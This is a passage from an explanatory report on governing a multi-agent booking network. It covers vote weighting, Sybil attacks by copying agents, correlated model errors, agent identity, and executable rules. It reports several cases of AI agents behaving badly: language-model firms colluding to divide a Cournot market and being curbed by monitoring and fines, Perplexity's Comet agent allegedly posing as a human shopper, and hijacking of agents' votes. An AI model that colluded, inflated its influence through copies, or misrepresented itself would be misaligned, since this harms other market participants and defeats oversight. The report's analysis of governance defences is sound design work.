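The committees behind MCP and A2A have named seats, so a company doesn't gain votes by running more agents. In the booking network, members vote on changes, so the charter has to define a member. The vote could belong to each agent, to each operator, to whoever brings in money or traffic, or to the people the agents act for.

### Counting the same three firms in different ways

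In this invented example, the network has only three firms. Firms A and B run ten agents each, and firm C, the hotel seller, runs two. Firm C proposes that the steward charge its registry fee only on flights, which would save firm C €10,000. Firms A and B oppose the proposal, and a simple majority of votes decides.

| Basis of the vote | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | How firm C could gain votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
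| Agents | 10 | 10 | 2 | Copy its agents |
| Operators | 1 | 1 | 1 | Register subsidiaries |
| Fees paid (€ thousand) | 30 | 60 | 10 | Pay more |
| Messages sent (thousand a day) | 50 | 40 | 10 | Have its agents message each other |
| Travellers served (thousand) | 20 | 30 | 5 | Report travellers who don't exist |

Firm C at first loses under every basis for weighing votes, but for different reasons. Giving each agent one vote favours whoever runs the most agents. A firm that divides a job among ten small agents gets ten times as many votes as a firm that gives the same job to one large agent.

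If each operator has one vote, firm C loses by two votes to one. In the full network of a hundred firms, this rule would let 51 small hotels outvote the airlines that carry most of the trade, and the airlines might leave.

Weighting votes by fees paid works like shareholder voting. Firm C would have to pay more than €80,000 in extra fees to outvote the others and save €10,000, so it has no reason to try. But firm B already pays more than half the fees, so it can decide everything alone.

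Weighting votes by usage seems fairer, because usage reflects how much each firm relies on the protocol, but firms can easily inflate it. *Internet 3.0* (2025) describes a simulated market with a clique of five to ten agents that mostly called one another. Of the four ranking methods compared, ranking by usage alone gave the clique the most weight, although its members were slightly slower and riskier than average. The experiment was about search rankings, but a vote weighted by usage would count the same calls. The steward could count only messages for which a firm paid a fee, but votes would then depend on money again.

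If votes depend on the number of people served, the same person can be counted more than once. The traveller who went to Lisbon is a customer of all three firms and appears in all three totals. Giving each traveller one vote would avoid this, but the network would need a register of travellers. If firm A's agents voted on behalf of its customers, firm A would in practice control 20,000 votes. Whether affected people should have a say at all is a separate question.

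### Copying agents to win a vote

Under a one-agent, one-vote rule, firm C can start 19 copies of its agents. It then has 21 of the 41 votes, a majority, and passes its proposal even though no new firm has joined and nobody has changed their mind.

This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many participants. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that it can distort any process that uses the number of agents as a signal, including reputation scores. A higher threshold hardly helps, because copies cost almost nothing. Firm C would need 40 agents in total to reach two thirds and 180 to reach nine tenths. Firms A and B could respond by copying their own agents, but the vote would then go to whoever was willing to pay for the most computing.

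According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, Moltbook, a social network for agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them, or one for every 88 agents. The researchers may have missed some people, and running many agents is not an attack. But if each agent had been given one vote, some people would have had far more votes than others.

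Identity checks stop firm C from impersonating firm A's agents, but not from registering copies of its own agents. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists this threat as a swarm of agents that each have a valid identity. For people, a network can require proof of personhood, which uses biometric data or social connections to show that each account belongs to a different person. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that neither method works for agents, which have no body, and that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct.

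The network could instead give new agents' votes less weight until they have a good record. If a new agent's vote counted for a hundredth of an established agent's, Firm C would need about 1,800 copies instead of 19, which is still cheap. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes such a reputation system, acknowledges this weakness and recommends combining the system with other measures, such as limits on how fast agents can register.

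### What deposits and votes per operator fix

A charge for each agent makes copying expensive. If firm C stands to save €10,000 and needs 19 copies, a non-refundable fee of more than €526 per agent would make the attack unprofitable. A refundable deposit has to be much larger, because firm C loses only the interest. If the steward held the deposit for a month and the interest rate were 5% a year, the deposit would have to exceed about €126,000 per agent. Firms A and B would each have to lock up more than €1.2 million for the agents they already run, and a small hotel could not join.

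*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) suggests making voters forfeit their deposit if they approve something provably malicious. That would deter attackers from voting to steal the network's funds. Firm C's vote for a lower fee is selfish but not malicious, so it would get its deposit back.

Charging for accounts also fails to stop wealthy holders from getting around quadratic voting, a popular way to limit their power. Many blockchain networks issue tokens and give each token one vote, which favours large holders. Under quadratic voting, an account with *w* tokens has √*w* votes, so a holder with 100 times as many tokens as someone else has only ten times the votes, provided each has one account. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, consider a holder who can divide tokens among many accounts, each costing *c* tokens to create and use. With a budget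 of *a* tokens, the holder does best by opening *a*/(2*c*) accounts, which gives a total of *a*/(2√*c*) votes, in proportion to the budget.

If an account's votes equal the square root of its tokens, 10,000 tokens in one account give 100 votes. If each account costs one token, the holder can instead spend 5,000 tokens on 5,000 accounts and put one of the remaining tokens in each, which gives 5,000 votes. Raising the cost to four tokens per account lowers the holder's maximum to 2,500 votes, still 25 times what a single account gives. The holder's votes also grow in proportion to their tokens, which the square root was supposed to prevent. A charge that rose steeply with each extra account could stop this, but the network would have to know which accounts belonged to the same person.

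Bennett and colleagues applied their model to the ten most recent completed proposals at each of five blockchain organisations. Under quadratic voting, splitting tokens across many accounts would have multiplied an attacker's votes by a factor of between 1,172 and 4,039. These are worst cases, because the model leaves out any response from other voters.

If each operator has one vote, firm C gains no votes by copying its two agents until it has 21. It can still register new companies, though, and it needs far fewer false members than it would if each agent had a vote. Two subsidiaries would give it three votes out of five. A company costs more to set up than an agent, but the network has to check each one much more carefully. The network could count all companies with the same owner as a single operator. That would catch subsidiaries, but not a separately owned firm that firm C pays to join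 and vote its way.

Counting operators also doesn't help if firm C breaks into the agent that casts firm A's vote. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats taking over other parties' agents as another form of Sybil attack. Because the stolen vote comes from a real member with a valid credential, the remedy is better security rather than a different way of counting.

### Why a thousand agents may be only two judges

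Members vote on some matters to settle what they want, and on others to answer a question that has a right answer, such as whether a security fix contains an error. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 gives the classic reason to put the second kind of question to many voters. If each voter is right more than half the time and judges independently, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% as the group grows. When each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 78% of the time, and a majority vote among 1,000 is almost never wrong.

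Agents that run on the same model do not judge independently. Let *n* be the number of votes and *r* the average correlation between them, where 0 means that one agent's mistake is no guide to another's and 1 means that they always make the same mistakes. The effective number of independent votes is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses variance to calculate how many independent votes, *m*, are equivalent to *n* correlated ones. If each vote is right with probability *p* and the average correlation between two votes is *r*, the share of correct votes has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. With *m* independent votes, the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal gives *m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

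| Number of agents | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

With *r* = 0.5, a thousand agents carry about as much information as two independent ones. The effective number never exceeds 1/*r*, however many agents join. If each agent is right 70% of the time, a majority of the thousand is right about 73% of the time, by the paper's approximation.

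The formula assumes that every voter is equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated. It also matches only the variance, so the 73% figure is rough.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly the errors of real models are correlated. He gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. He took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models' votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. A second method, which does not assume equal correlations, gave almost the same result. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed,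 they were still wrong 9% of the time.

Kohli tested only classification and preference tasks, and on ambiguous sentences the annotators' majority may not be the right answer. But a legal benchmark produced a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

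Copies of one model are even more alike. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. When they asked the same model the same question several times, the median correlation was 1.00. It was about 0.6 between models from different developers. They measured the correlation between the tendencies behind the votes, not between the votes themselves, so these figures can't be used directly in the formula above. Agents in the booking network would also get different instructions and data from their operators, which should make them less alike than repeated runs of one model.

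Correlated mistakes also make a high voting threshold less protective. Suppose five agents review security fixes, and each wrongly approves a bad fix 25% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five will approve a bad fix about 0.1% of the time. That rises to 25% if they always make the same mistakes, so requiring unanimity protects no better than using one reviewer. Li and Hai found that allowing for correlation changed the best threshold in about 41% of cases, but reduced losses much less than accounting for which mistakes were worse.

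Törnberg recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each judgment before the reviewers see one another's. Kohli's results suggest that using different models will not help much on its own. Models from the same developer were only slightly more alike than models from different ones, and the three most similar pairs came from different developers. Kohli estimates that groups of ten human annotators were equivalent to four to six independent votes, so adding people to a panel may be more useful than adding another brand of model.

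None of this justifies reducing anyone's vote on a question about members' interests. If 60 hotels all want a fourteen-day refund period, their votes are highly correlated, but they are still 60 businesses with something to lose. The effective number is useful for choosing a panel to check a security fix, not for deciding how much a hotel's vote should count. The exception is when firms let agents work out what is good for them, because if 60 hotels rely on one model and it misreads a proposal, they may all vote against their own interests.

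### Identity, records and accountability

Any basis for weighing votes except money requires the network to know who its participants are. Hadfield and Koh argue that markets for agents will need digital institutions to structure agents' transactions and settle their disputes. People and companies already have such institutions. They point out that legal identity is an invention. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames on its subjects to tax and conscript them, and an Athenian man had to be registered in his father's village before he could own land or use the courts. A company today must register with a state before it can sue or be sued there, but agents have no equivalent registration.

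Registering every agent to a person or organisation that is responsible for everything it does is one of two ways Hadfield and Koh describe to make agents accountable. Registration suits a network that gives votes to operators, but it conflicts with ordinary legal principles. Courts seldom hold people liable for acts they could not foresee or prevent, and an agent told only to make a million dollars may do many things its operator could not foresee.

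The other way is to treat agents as the law treats corporations, which can own assets and be sued in their own names. Each agent would need assets that a court could seize. This would bring back the original voting problem, because firm C could turn each of its 19 copies into a legal person. The law would have to require each agent to hold enough assets to make that expensive, and the requirement would then work like a deposit.

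Institutions must also decide what records to keep. A permanent record lets others avoid an agent that broke a contract, but the breach may have been an accident. Hadfield and Koh note that erasing old records can stop business from flowing to a few agents with long histories. They also ask whether agents should be able to sell their records. If the network gave more votes to agents with good records, anyone who bought a record would also be buying votes.

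Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, set out the technical parts of such a system. Hadfield is one of the co-authors, so the two works are not independent support for the idea. Chan and colleagues propose three tools for attributing actions:

- Identity binding verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions.
- Certification lets somebody make, check and withdraw claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without approval.
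- An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running instance of an agent, and can carry the other two.

If firm C makes 19 copies of its agent, agent IDs would distinguish the copies, and identity binding would trace them all to firm C. A certificate could also state which model each agent runs on, which would help the steward choose a varied panel. But a certificate's reliability depends on its issuer. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the sites TRUSTe certified were less trustworthy than others. Chan and colleagues present their tools as directions for research, not as a tested system.

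Chaffer, in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, proposes that standards for identifying agents should also record the limits of each agent's authority and let its operator revoke that authority. This matters for voting because a firm may have authorised an agent to book hotels without meaning to let it vote on the charter.

### Who keeps the list of voters

Whoever controls registration can change the result of a vote without persuading anyone. Suppose 60 of a network's 100 firms support a new fee that needs a two-thirds majority. If the registrar suspends ten opponents over expired paperwork, the supporters make up 60 of the remaining 90 firms, exactly two thirds, and the fee passes. Admitting 20 new supporters would have the same effect, with 80 votes out of 120. The registrar also decides whether two companies with a shared investor count as one operator or two.

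The charter's nine-tenths rule for changing who may vote would not stop this, because the registrar is only applying the existing rules. The charter could make it harder by fixing the list of voters before anyone publishes a proposal, requiring written reasons for refusing or suspending a firm, and giving appeals to a body that the steward does not appoint. But a firm that joins the day after the list is fixed would be bound by a decision it could not vote on.

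Whoever controls registration also decides who can trade. Chaffer warns that if agents depend on central registries for their identity, a few gatekeepers will determine what they can do. He discusses Amazon's November 2025 lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet agent shopped on Amazon for its users. Amazon alleged that Comet posed as a human customer using Chrome. Perplexity replied that the agent was acting with its users' permission. Chaffer agrees with Amazon that agents must identify themselves, but he wants the credentials to come from open protocols so that they work on any platform. Chan and colleagues raise a similar concern about ID systems that do not recognise one another. They compare this to a restaurant that cannot move its Yelp profile to Google, and note that the barrier can help a dominant company by shutting out rivals.

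Having several registrars would reduce the power of any one of them, but firm C could then register once with each. To catch this, the registrars would have to compare their lists, and whoever ran the comparison would have much of the power that the network was trying to divide. *Toward Web 4.0* treats ensuring that each agent's operator counts once, without trusting a single registrar, as an unsolved problem.

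### Privacy and small firms

Mandatory identification has drawbacks even when the registrar is honest. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that less anonymity can endanger people's safety, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. Stolen identity data could also help attackers find valuable targets. And the paperwork is the same for small businesses as for large ones. If registration takes a week of staff time, an airline will hardly notice, but the owner of a small hotel may decide not to join.

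Identification need not be public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the names and release them only when someone has a good reason to ask, such as a legal claim. Internet service providers already do something similar in criminal investigations. Or the intermediary could confirm only that a real person is responsible for an agent. For voting, it would also have to confirm that no operator held two votes.

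Having an intermediary keep the voter list secret protects the small hotel from the other members, but the intermediary could still leak or misuse the data. Secrecy also makes fraud harder to detect. Firm B may recognise a new member on a public list as firm C's subsidiary, but if the list is secret, everyone has to rely on the intermediary to notice. The network could let an outside auditor inspect the full list, though this would give one more party access to the names.

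The network can also require identification for fewer activities. People could read the protocol or report a security flaw without giving a name, so a whistleblower could still come forward. Voting would require identification, because the network can't enforce one vote per operator unless somebody can tell the operators apart. Refunds would too, because the steward has to know whom to pursue. A small hotel would therefore have to identify itself to sell rooms, but it could do so once for both voting and refunds.

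Identification is a burden on small firms, but they would also suffer most without it. Firm C's 19 copies could outvote the small hotel as easily as they outvoted firms A and B, and the hotel has less money to copy its own agents in response. The alternatives are also worse for the hotel, because voting by money would give it almost no votes and a deposit of €126,000 would keep it out. The steward could reduce the burden by checking small firms free of charge and accepting the business registration they already have. Firms from countries with poor public registers would still find it harder to prove who they are.

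## Rules that software can read, enforce and change while running

Suppose the members of the booking network vote to cut the refund period from fourteen days to seven. Engineers at about a hundred firms then have to read the new clause, decide what it means and rewrite their agents to match. Some will misread it or finish late. As an alternative, computer scientists have worked since the 1990s on writing rules in a form that software can execute, so that one program can check every participant's actions against the same text.

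### Electronic institutions

Pablo Noriega, Carles Sierra and Marc Esteva, computer scientists in Barcelona, developed what they called electronic institutions. Noriega's 1997 doctoral thesis took as its model a Spanish fish market, where buyers and sellers did not need to trust one another because the market house admitted them, ran the auction and settled the accounts.

An electronic institution has roles, such as buyer, seller and auctioneer, each with its own permitted actions. Participants meet in scenes, which are conversations with one purpose, such as admission, bidding or settlement. Each scene's specification lists the stages the conversation can reach and which message from which role moves it to the next stage. A map of the whole institution shows which scenes a participant may enter after leaving another.

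The booking protocol could have scenes for admission, offers, bookings and cancellations. After firm B's agent cancelled the Lisbon flight, the cancellation scene would accept a refund notice from firm B or a complaint from firm A, but not a new price for the same seat.

In 2004, Esteva and colleagues presented AMELI, a program that runs such institutions. Each agent connects through a piece of software called a governor, which passes on a message only if the scene permits it at that point. The governor does not check the reasoning behind a message, so agents from different builders can take part.

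*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) draws on this tradition and its distinction between regimentation, which makes a forbidden move impossible, and enforcement, which leaves it possible but relies on detecting and punishing it. A governor can regiment the format of firm B's messages but not the refund, because firm B pays from its own bank account. The steward could bring the payment inside the system by holding each traveller's money until the flight departs. Refunds would then be automatic, but a seller that takes €1 million of bookings a month, on average two months before departure, would be waiting for about €2 million at any time.

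### Changing a protocol while it runs

The designers of an early electronic institution fixed its rules before anybody joined. *Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Alexander Artikis, 2009) lets participants change some of the rules while the system is running. The designers mark the parts that may change, which Artikis calls degrees of freedom. In the booking protocol, these could include the length of the refund period and the penalty for late payment.

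Everyday business follows a lower-level protocol. When a participant proposes a change, the software checks whether the conditions for considering it are met, then opens a higher-level protocol, such as a vote. If the vote succeeds, the software puts the new value into the lower-level protocol, and business continues. A third protocol can change the voting procedure in the same way, much as Ostrom's constitutional rules govern collective-choice rules. The designers decide how many levels there are, and nobody can change the top level from inside the system.

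Artikis treats every possible combination of settings as a point in a space, which lets designers measure how far apart two versions are and forbid large jumps. If each change could move the refund period by at most three days, cutting it from fourteen days to seven would take three votes, or 180 days with a sixty-day comment period for each vote. The limit gives sellers time to adapt, but it delays good and bad changes equally.

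Here is one way to write the refund rule and its amendment rule in pseudocode, a simplified notation for programs:

```
refund_days = 14

RULE refund
  when a seller confirms a booking:
      booking.limit = refund_days
  when the seller cancels that booking:
      the seller must repay booking.price within booking.limit days
  if the limit passes with no payment on record:
      write the breach to the log
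      suspend the seller's listing until it pays

RULE amend_refund
  when a member proposes a new value for refund_days:
      reject it unless it is a whole number from 1 to 30
      voters = the members on the list at this moment
      collect comments for 60 days, then hold a vote
      if yes votes >= two thirds of voters:
          refund_days = the new value
      write the proposal, the votes and the result to the log
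```

Some of these lines settle questions that a written clause might leave open. One line makes each booking keep the limit that applied when the seller confirmed it. Without it, cutting the period to seven days would immediately put firm B in breach over any refund it had owed for ten days. Another fixes the list of voters before the debate starts, as a safeguard against the registrar.

The range from 1 to 30 prevents a majority from setting the period at 10,000 days, which would abolish refunds without repealing the rule. This procedure can change only `refund_days`, not the two-thirds threshold or the comment period, which the steward's board controls in the booking network. Members using this procedure can only choose a number, but language-model agents have since written whole laws in Python.

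### Ostrom's principles as a program

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom identified eight design principles that long-lasting institutions for shared resources tended to follow. These institutions have clear boundaries, so everyone knows who may use the resource. Their rules suit local conditions, and the people under those rules can help change them. Monitors answer to the users, penalties start small and rise with repeated offences, and users have an easy way to settle disputes. Outside authorities accept the users' right to organise. Large institutions consist of smaller ones, each with its own rules.

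In *Axiomatization of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organizing Institutions* (2012), Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis wrote the first six principles in the event calculus, a formal logic for working out what is true at a given time from a record of events. If the steward admits firm B in March and expels it in June, a program can deduce that firm B was a member in May and could vote then. Their rules cover admission, allocation, voting, monitoring, sanctions and appeals, and a computer could run them directly.

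They then simulated agents that drew on a common resource and sometimes broke the rules, varying how many of the principles were in force. The more principles an institution used, the more likely it was to sustain the resource while keeping a high membership. This supports Ostrom's finding that the principles work together. But the simulated agents behaved as programmed, so the experiment could not show how agents that look for loopholes would respond. A refund network also does not deplete a shared stock the way farmers deplete a canal.

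### Governance graphs

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues apply executable rules to language-model agents. Their system centres on a governance graph, which defines the standings a participant can have and the permitted moves between them. A participant starts as active, and evidence of a violation can move it to a warning, then a fine, then suspension. Warnings and suspensions expire, and a participant that has paid fines can return to good standing after a period of good behaviour.

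A public file, the manifest, contains the graph, the size of each penalty and the conditions for each move. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write the manifest's rules in an extended form of Crawford and Ostrom's grammar. A program called the Oracle uses fixed formulas, not a language model, to look for violations. A second program, the Controller, applies penalties only by making moves listed in the manifest.

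The Controller records every action in an append-only log. Each entry includes a digest, a short code computed from the contents of the manifest file. If someone altered the manifest, its digest would no longer match the one in the log.

In the booking network, firm B might receive a warning for its first late refund and a fine for its second. After more late refunds, the Controller would suspend its listing for a month. If firm B then paid on time for two months, its next fine could fall by one level. Without a way to reduce its penalties, a suspended firm would have little reason to start paying promptly and more reason to return under a new name.

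### When a penalty deters

A rational firm follows a rule if it expects to lose more from breaking it than it would gain. Let *g* be the gain, *p* the probability of detection and *S* the sanction. Breaking the rule does not pay if

*pS* > *g*

Suppose firm B gains €20,000 by withholding refunds and loses €50,000 if the steward catches it. Its expected loss exceeds its gain only if the chance of detection is above 20/50, or 40%. The steward can raise the sanction instead of watching more closely. With a sanction of €100,000, a detection rate above 20% would be enough.

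The gain and the chance of detection must be measured over the same period. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues define the gain per round but the chance of detection per monitoring window, which could include several rounds. If firm B gained 20 every month and the steward checked every third month, firm B would have gained 60 by each check, so a sanction of 50 would not deter it even if detection were certain.

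Mistaken penalties also weaken deterrence, because a firm that complies may still be penalised. If *q* is the chance that the steward wrongly penalises an honest firm, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*S* > *g*. If *q* is 10%, firm B complies only if the chance of catching a real violation exceeds 50%, up from 40%.

The sanction must also be hard to escape. If firm B can abandon an account that owes 50 and register another company for 10, it loses only 10. Breaking the rule for a gain of 20 would then be profitable even if B were caught every time.

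### The Cournot experiment

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested their graph in a Cournot market, an economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. They built on a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues with two firms and two products. The price of each product started at 100 and fell by 0.5 for each unit sold, so a total output of 80 gave a price of 60. Each firm could make up to 100 units per round, at a cost of 40 per unit for one product and 50 for the other.

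In Lin and colleagues' experiment, language models ran the firms. The models could not talk to each other, but they saw past production, prices and profits, and kept notes between rounds. Firms with different costs often divided the market, each concentrating on the product it made more cheaply. One firm might make 80 units of a product and its rival only 5, which left little competition between sellers.

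Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the agents tried to maximise profit with no rules against collusion. In the second, their instructions included a ban on coordinating output or dividing the market, and a warning that somebody might be monitoring them. In the third, which used the governance graph, the agents received a notice before each decision of their status, their penalties and how to recover good standing. Fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200.

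If dividing the market raised a firm's profit by 20, from 80 to 100, the smallest fine would take 35 and deter the firm only if the chance of detection were above 57%. This threshold would fall to 27% at the 75% rate and 20% at the 100% rate.

The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three pairings matched a model with itself and three mixed two models. Each pairing played fifteen times, for 90 runs in each condition.

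Some specialisation is normal when costs differ, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared each run with the outcome in which neither firm could gain by changing only its own output. They combined measures of how far each firm specialised and how concentrated the supply of each product was into a scale from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

| Result | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
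|---|---|---|---|
| Average level of collusion | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Concentration above the competitive benchmark | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The graph reduced the average level in all six pairings. The written ban had little overall effect, and the average rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both agents were GPT-5 Mini. These results are good evidence that penalties can influence such agents more than a ban alone. A significance test that treats each pairing as one observation gives *p* = 0.031, the lowest value it can produce with six pairings.

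The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the fines, because the notices also advised agents to diversify across products and no condition gave that advice without penalties. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tuned the graph's settings in earlier runs, then fixed them for the main comparison. They don't report similar tuning of the written ban.

Another problem is that the Oracle monitored concentration and specialisation, the same quantities that defined the result. Agents might have kept prices high in another way, such as by both producing less of everything. Lower profits suggest that they did not fully succeed, but the fines account for part of the fall. One test for recovering good standing measures concentration by adding the squares of the two firms' market shares, and passes any total up to 0.65. A firm could supply about 77% of a product and pass this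 test, although it might fail the check on specialisation.

Enforcement was also frequent. Across the 90 runs, the Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It refused another 244 requests for suspension because the evidence had not lasted long enough. Only nine runs had no enforcement, so the penalties did not simply deter violations. A refund system that penalised sellers this often would need a quick way to correct its mistakes.

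The manifest stayed fixed during each run, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues leave rules for updating it to future work. Their experiment therefore examines whether software can enforce a rule but does not address who should be able to change it.

### A rule change from two accepted proposals to three

de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, let language models change a decision rule within fixed limits. They used six modules, three running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4. Each module judged one quality, such as simplicity, low cost or sound proofs. Together they assessed six proposals for a method that lets computers agree even if some of them fail or lie. All six proposals had already passed the study's basic technical requirements.

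The group accepted none of the six proposals when any module could veto, and all six when the system averaged the modules' scores and accepted anything above 0.6. The modules then designed a rule between these extremes, which the study calls version 1.0. It rejected a proposal if another was at least as good for every module and better for one, or if any module scored it too far below its own favourite. Each remaining proposal had to gain enough supporters within a limited number of rounds and have no unresolved technical objections. This rule accepted two of the six.

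The modules then suggested changes to the rule's settings, including how far a proposal could fall below a module's favourite. At least four modules had to approve a revision, and an external check had to confirm that it preserved the invariants, which are conditions that no revision could remove. The system could not accept a proposal that failed the basic requirements. It had to reach each decision in a finite number of steps and log the reasons, and every change had to be reversible. Five modules approved the revision, and three proposals passed under version 2.0.

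The increase from two to three is 50%, but it comes from one extra proposal in one run, and it might have disappeared if the same models had repeated their assessments. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz made only one revision, so they cannot tell whether further changes would improve the rule, cycle without improving it or slowly weaken it. They did not test modules that tried to manipulate the process, and they checked the invariants by inspection, not by formal proof.

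The number of proposals accepted also doesn't measure the quality of the decisions. By that count, the simple average would rank first, because it accepted all six. The modules had seen the results of version 1.0 before they revised it, and they tested the revision on the same six proposals. If the revision loosened the limits, as the result suggests, the number accepted could hardly have fallen. The proposals' labels also match the names of the six modules, so each module may have been judging its own work along with that of the others.

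The study shows that models can propose a change, vote on it and pass it through an outside check before it takes effect. The booking network could use a similar arrangement to let agents adjust the refund period between 1 and 30 days. The study offers no evidence that the agents would choose a good refund period, or that it would be safe to let them change those limits.

### What MCP and A2A can express

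These experiments used purpose-built software, but firms in the booking network would have to send votes and penalties over the protocols they already use. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, examined how well five protocols, including MCP and A2A, support group decisions. They checked each protocol for six functions: membership, structured debate, voting, a record of dissent, referral to a human authority, and an audit trail. A protocol could score two points for each function.

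MCP and A2A each scored one point out of twelve. MCP earned partial credit for audit, and A2A earned it for membership, because an agent card identifies an agent and its skills. Kang and Diponegoro gave credit only for what a specification itself defines. A network can hold a vote by sending ballots as ordinary A2A messages, but the protocol does not define what a ballot is or how to count it.

The findings on voting and dissent are convincing. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the July 2026 changes to MCP, and none adds a ballot, quorum or record of dissent. A2A's four example extensions cover personal context, timestamps, tracing and routing, and none covers voting or dissent. An agent card does not show that a network has admitted an agent or given its operator a vote.

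Kang and Diponegoro's claim that both protocols lack any form of human escalation is too strong. Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), an MCP server can ask a user for information before it finishes a request. The user can accept, decline or close the question without choosing. If firm B's server needs consent to a €200 change fee, it returns a request for input. Firm A's software shows the question to the traveller, then resends the original request with the answer. Kang and Diponegoro mention this feature but exclude it because it asks a user for input rather than referring a group decision to somebody with authority.

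Kang and Diponegoro do not discuss two similar features of A2A. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* describes a task status for an agent that needs more user input to proceed. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes another for a task that needs authorisation, and gives the example of an agent that must get approval before restarting a payment service. Both protocols provide a way to stop and ask, but neither specifies which cases need approval or who may give it. Kang and Diponegoro's definition includes both conditions and mechanisms, so "partial" would be a fairer mark than "absent".

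The audit finding is partly out of date. MCP received partial credit for its structured responses and its sessions, but the July version removed sessions. The same version started phasing out MCP's own logging feature but documented a standard way to label requests so that engineers can trace them across systems. These labels help reconstruct what happened, but they do not prevent somebody from altering the records.

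Kang and Diponegoro also found no governance extensions for A2A more than six months after its release. A2A had in fact been public for about fourteen months, which would strengthen their point. A possible counterexample is "governed execution", a required A2A extension listed in the documentation of T-Systems, an IT services company. The name suggests controls on what an agent does, not a system of voting, and the documentation is undated, so the extension may be newer than their analysis. An Internet-Draft on the IETF website proposes behavioural policies and an append-only audit log to complement A2A and MCP, but anyone can submit such a draft, and it is not a standard.

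| What the booking network needs | MCP, July 2026 version | A2A version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the protocol version in use | Yes, in every request | Yes, in a header; without one, version 0.3 applies |
| Pause a task and ask for approval | Yes | Yes |
| Define when to ask, and whom | No | No |
| List the members and their votes | No | No |
| Count votes and record dissent | No | No |
| Keep a log that reveals tampering | No | No |
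| Add a network's own rules as an extension | Yes | Yes |

The last row matters most for the booking network. A2A's *Extension and Protocol Binding Governance* lets anyone publish an extension without the project's approval, and an extension can add new stages to a task. The members could publish one for refund votes. Firm A's agent would attach its ballot to an ordinary message, labelled with the extension's unique address so that the steward's agent would recognise it. A2A would deliver the ballot, but the network would still need its own program to check the list of voters and count the votes.

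A2A's guidance, as AGNTCY reports it, tells developers to treat extension data from outsiders as untrusted and forbids extensions that bypass an agent's main security controls. A successful vote therefore could not open firm B's database to the steward unless firm B's security settings allowed it.

Kang and Diponegoro thought MCP less suitable for such additions because it connects agents to tools rather than to one another. MCP has since gained a formal system for extensions, which can change on their own schedule and have their own path through the proposal process (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The steward could offer "submit ballot" as an MCP tool, but members would then reach one another only through the steward's server.

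### Vague terms, unforeseen cases and control of the checker

A program needs a definite test for every condition, but many useful rules contain vague words. H. L. A. Hart argued that general words have a core of clear cases and an edge of doubtful ones. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but may not cover a bicycle. Similarly, if the refund clause excuses late payment in "extraordinary circumstances", a volcanic eruption plainly qualifies, but a strike that the airline's staff announced a month earlier may not.

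Programmers could replace the phrase with a number, such as a wind speed above 90 kilometres an hour at the airport. Sellers could then withhold refunds for unprofitable flights whenever the wind reached 91. The program could instead ask a language model to judge each case, but whoever chose the model and wrote its instructions would have much of the discretion that the members had tried to remove. The program could also mark the case as disputed and send it to the steward's panel. This would keep the phrase's flexibility but take longer.

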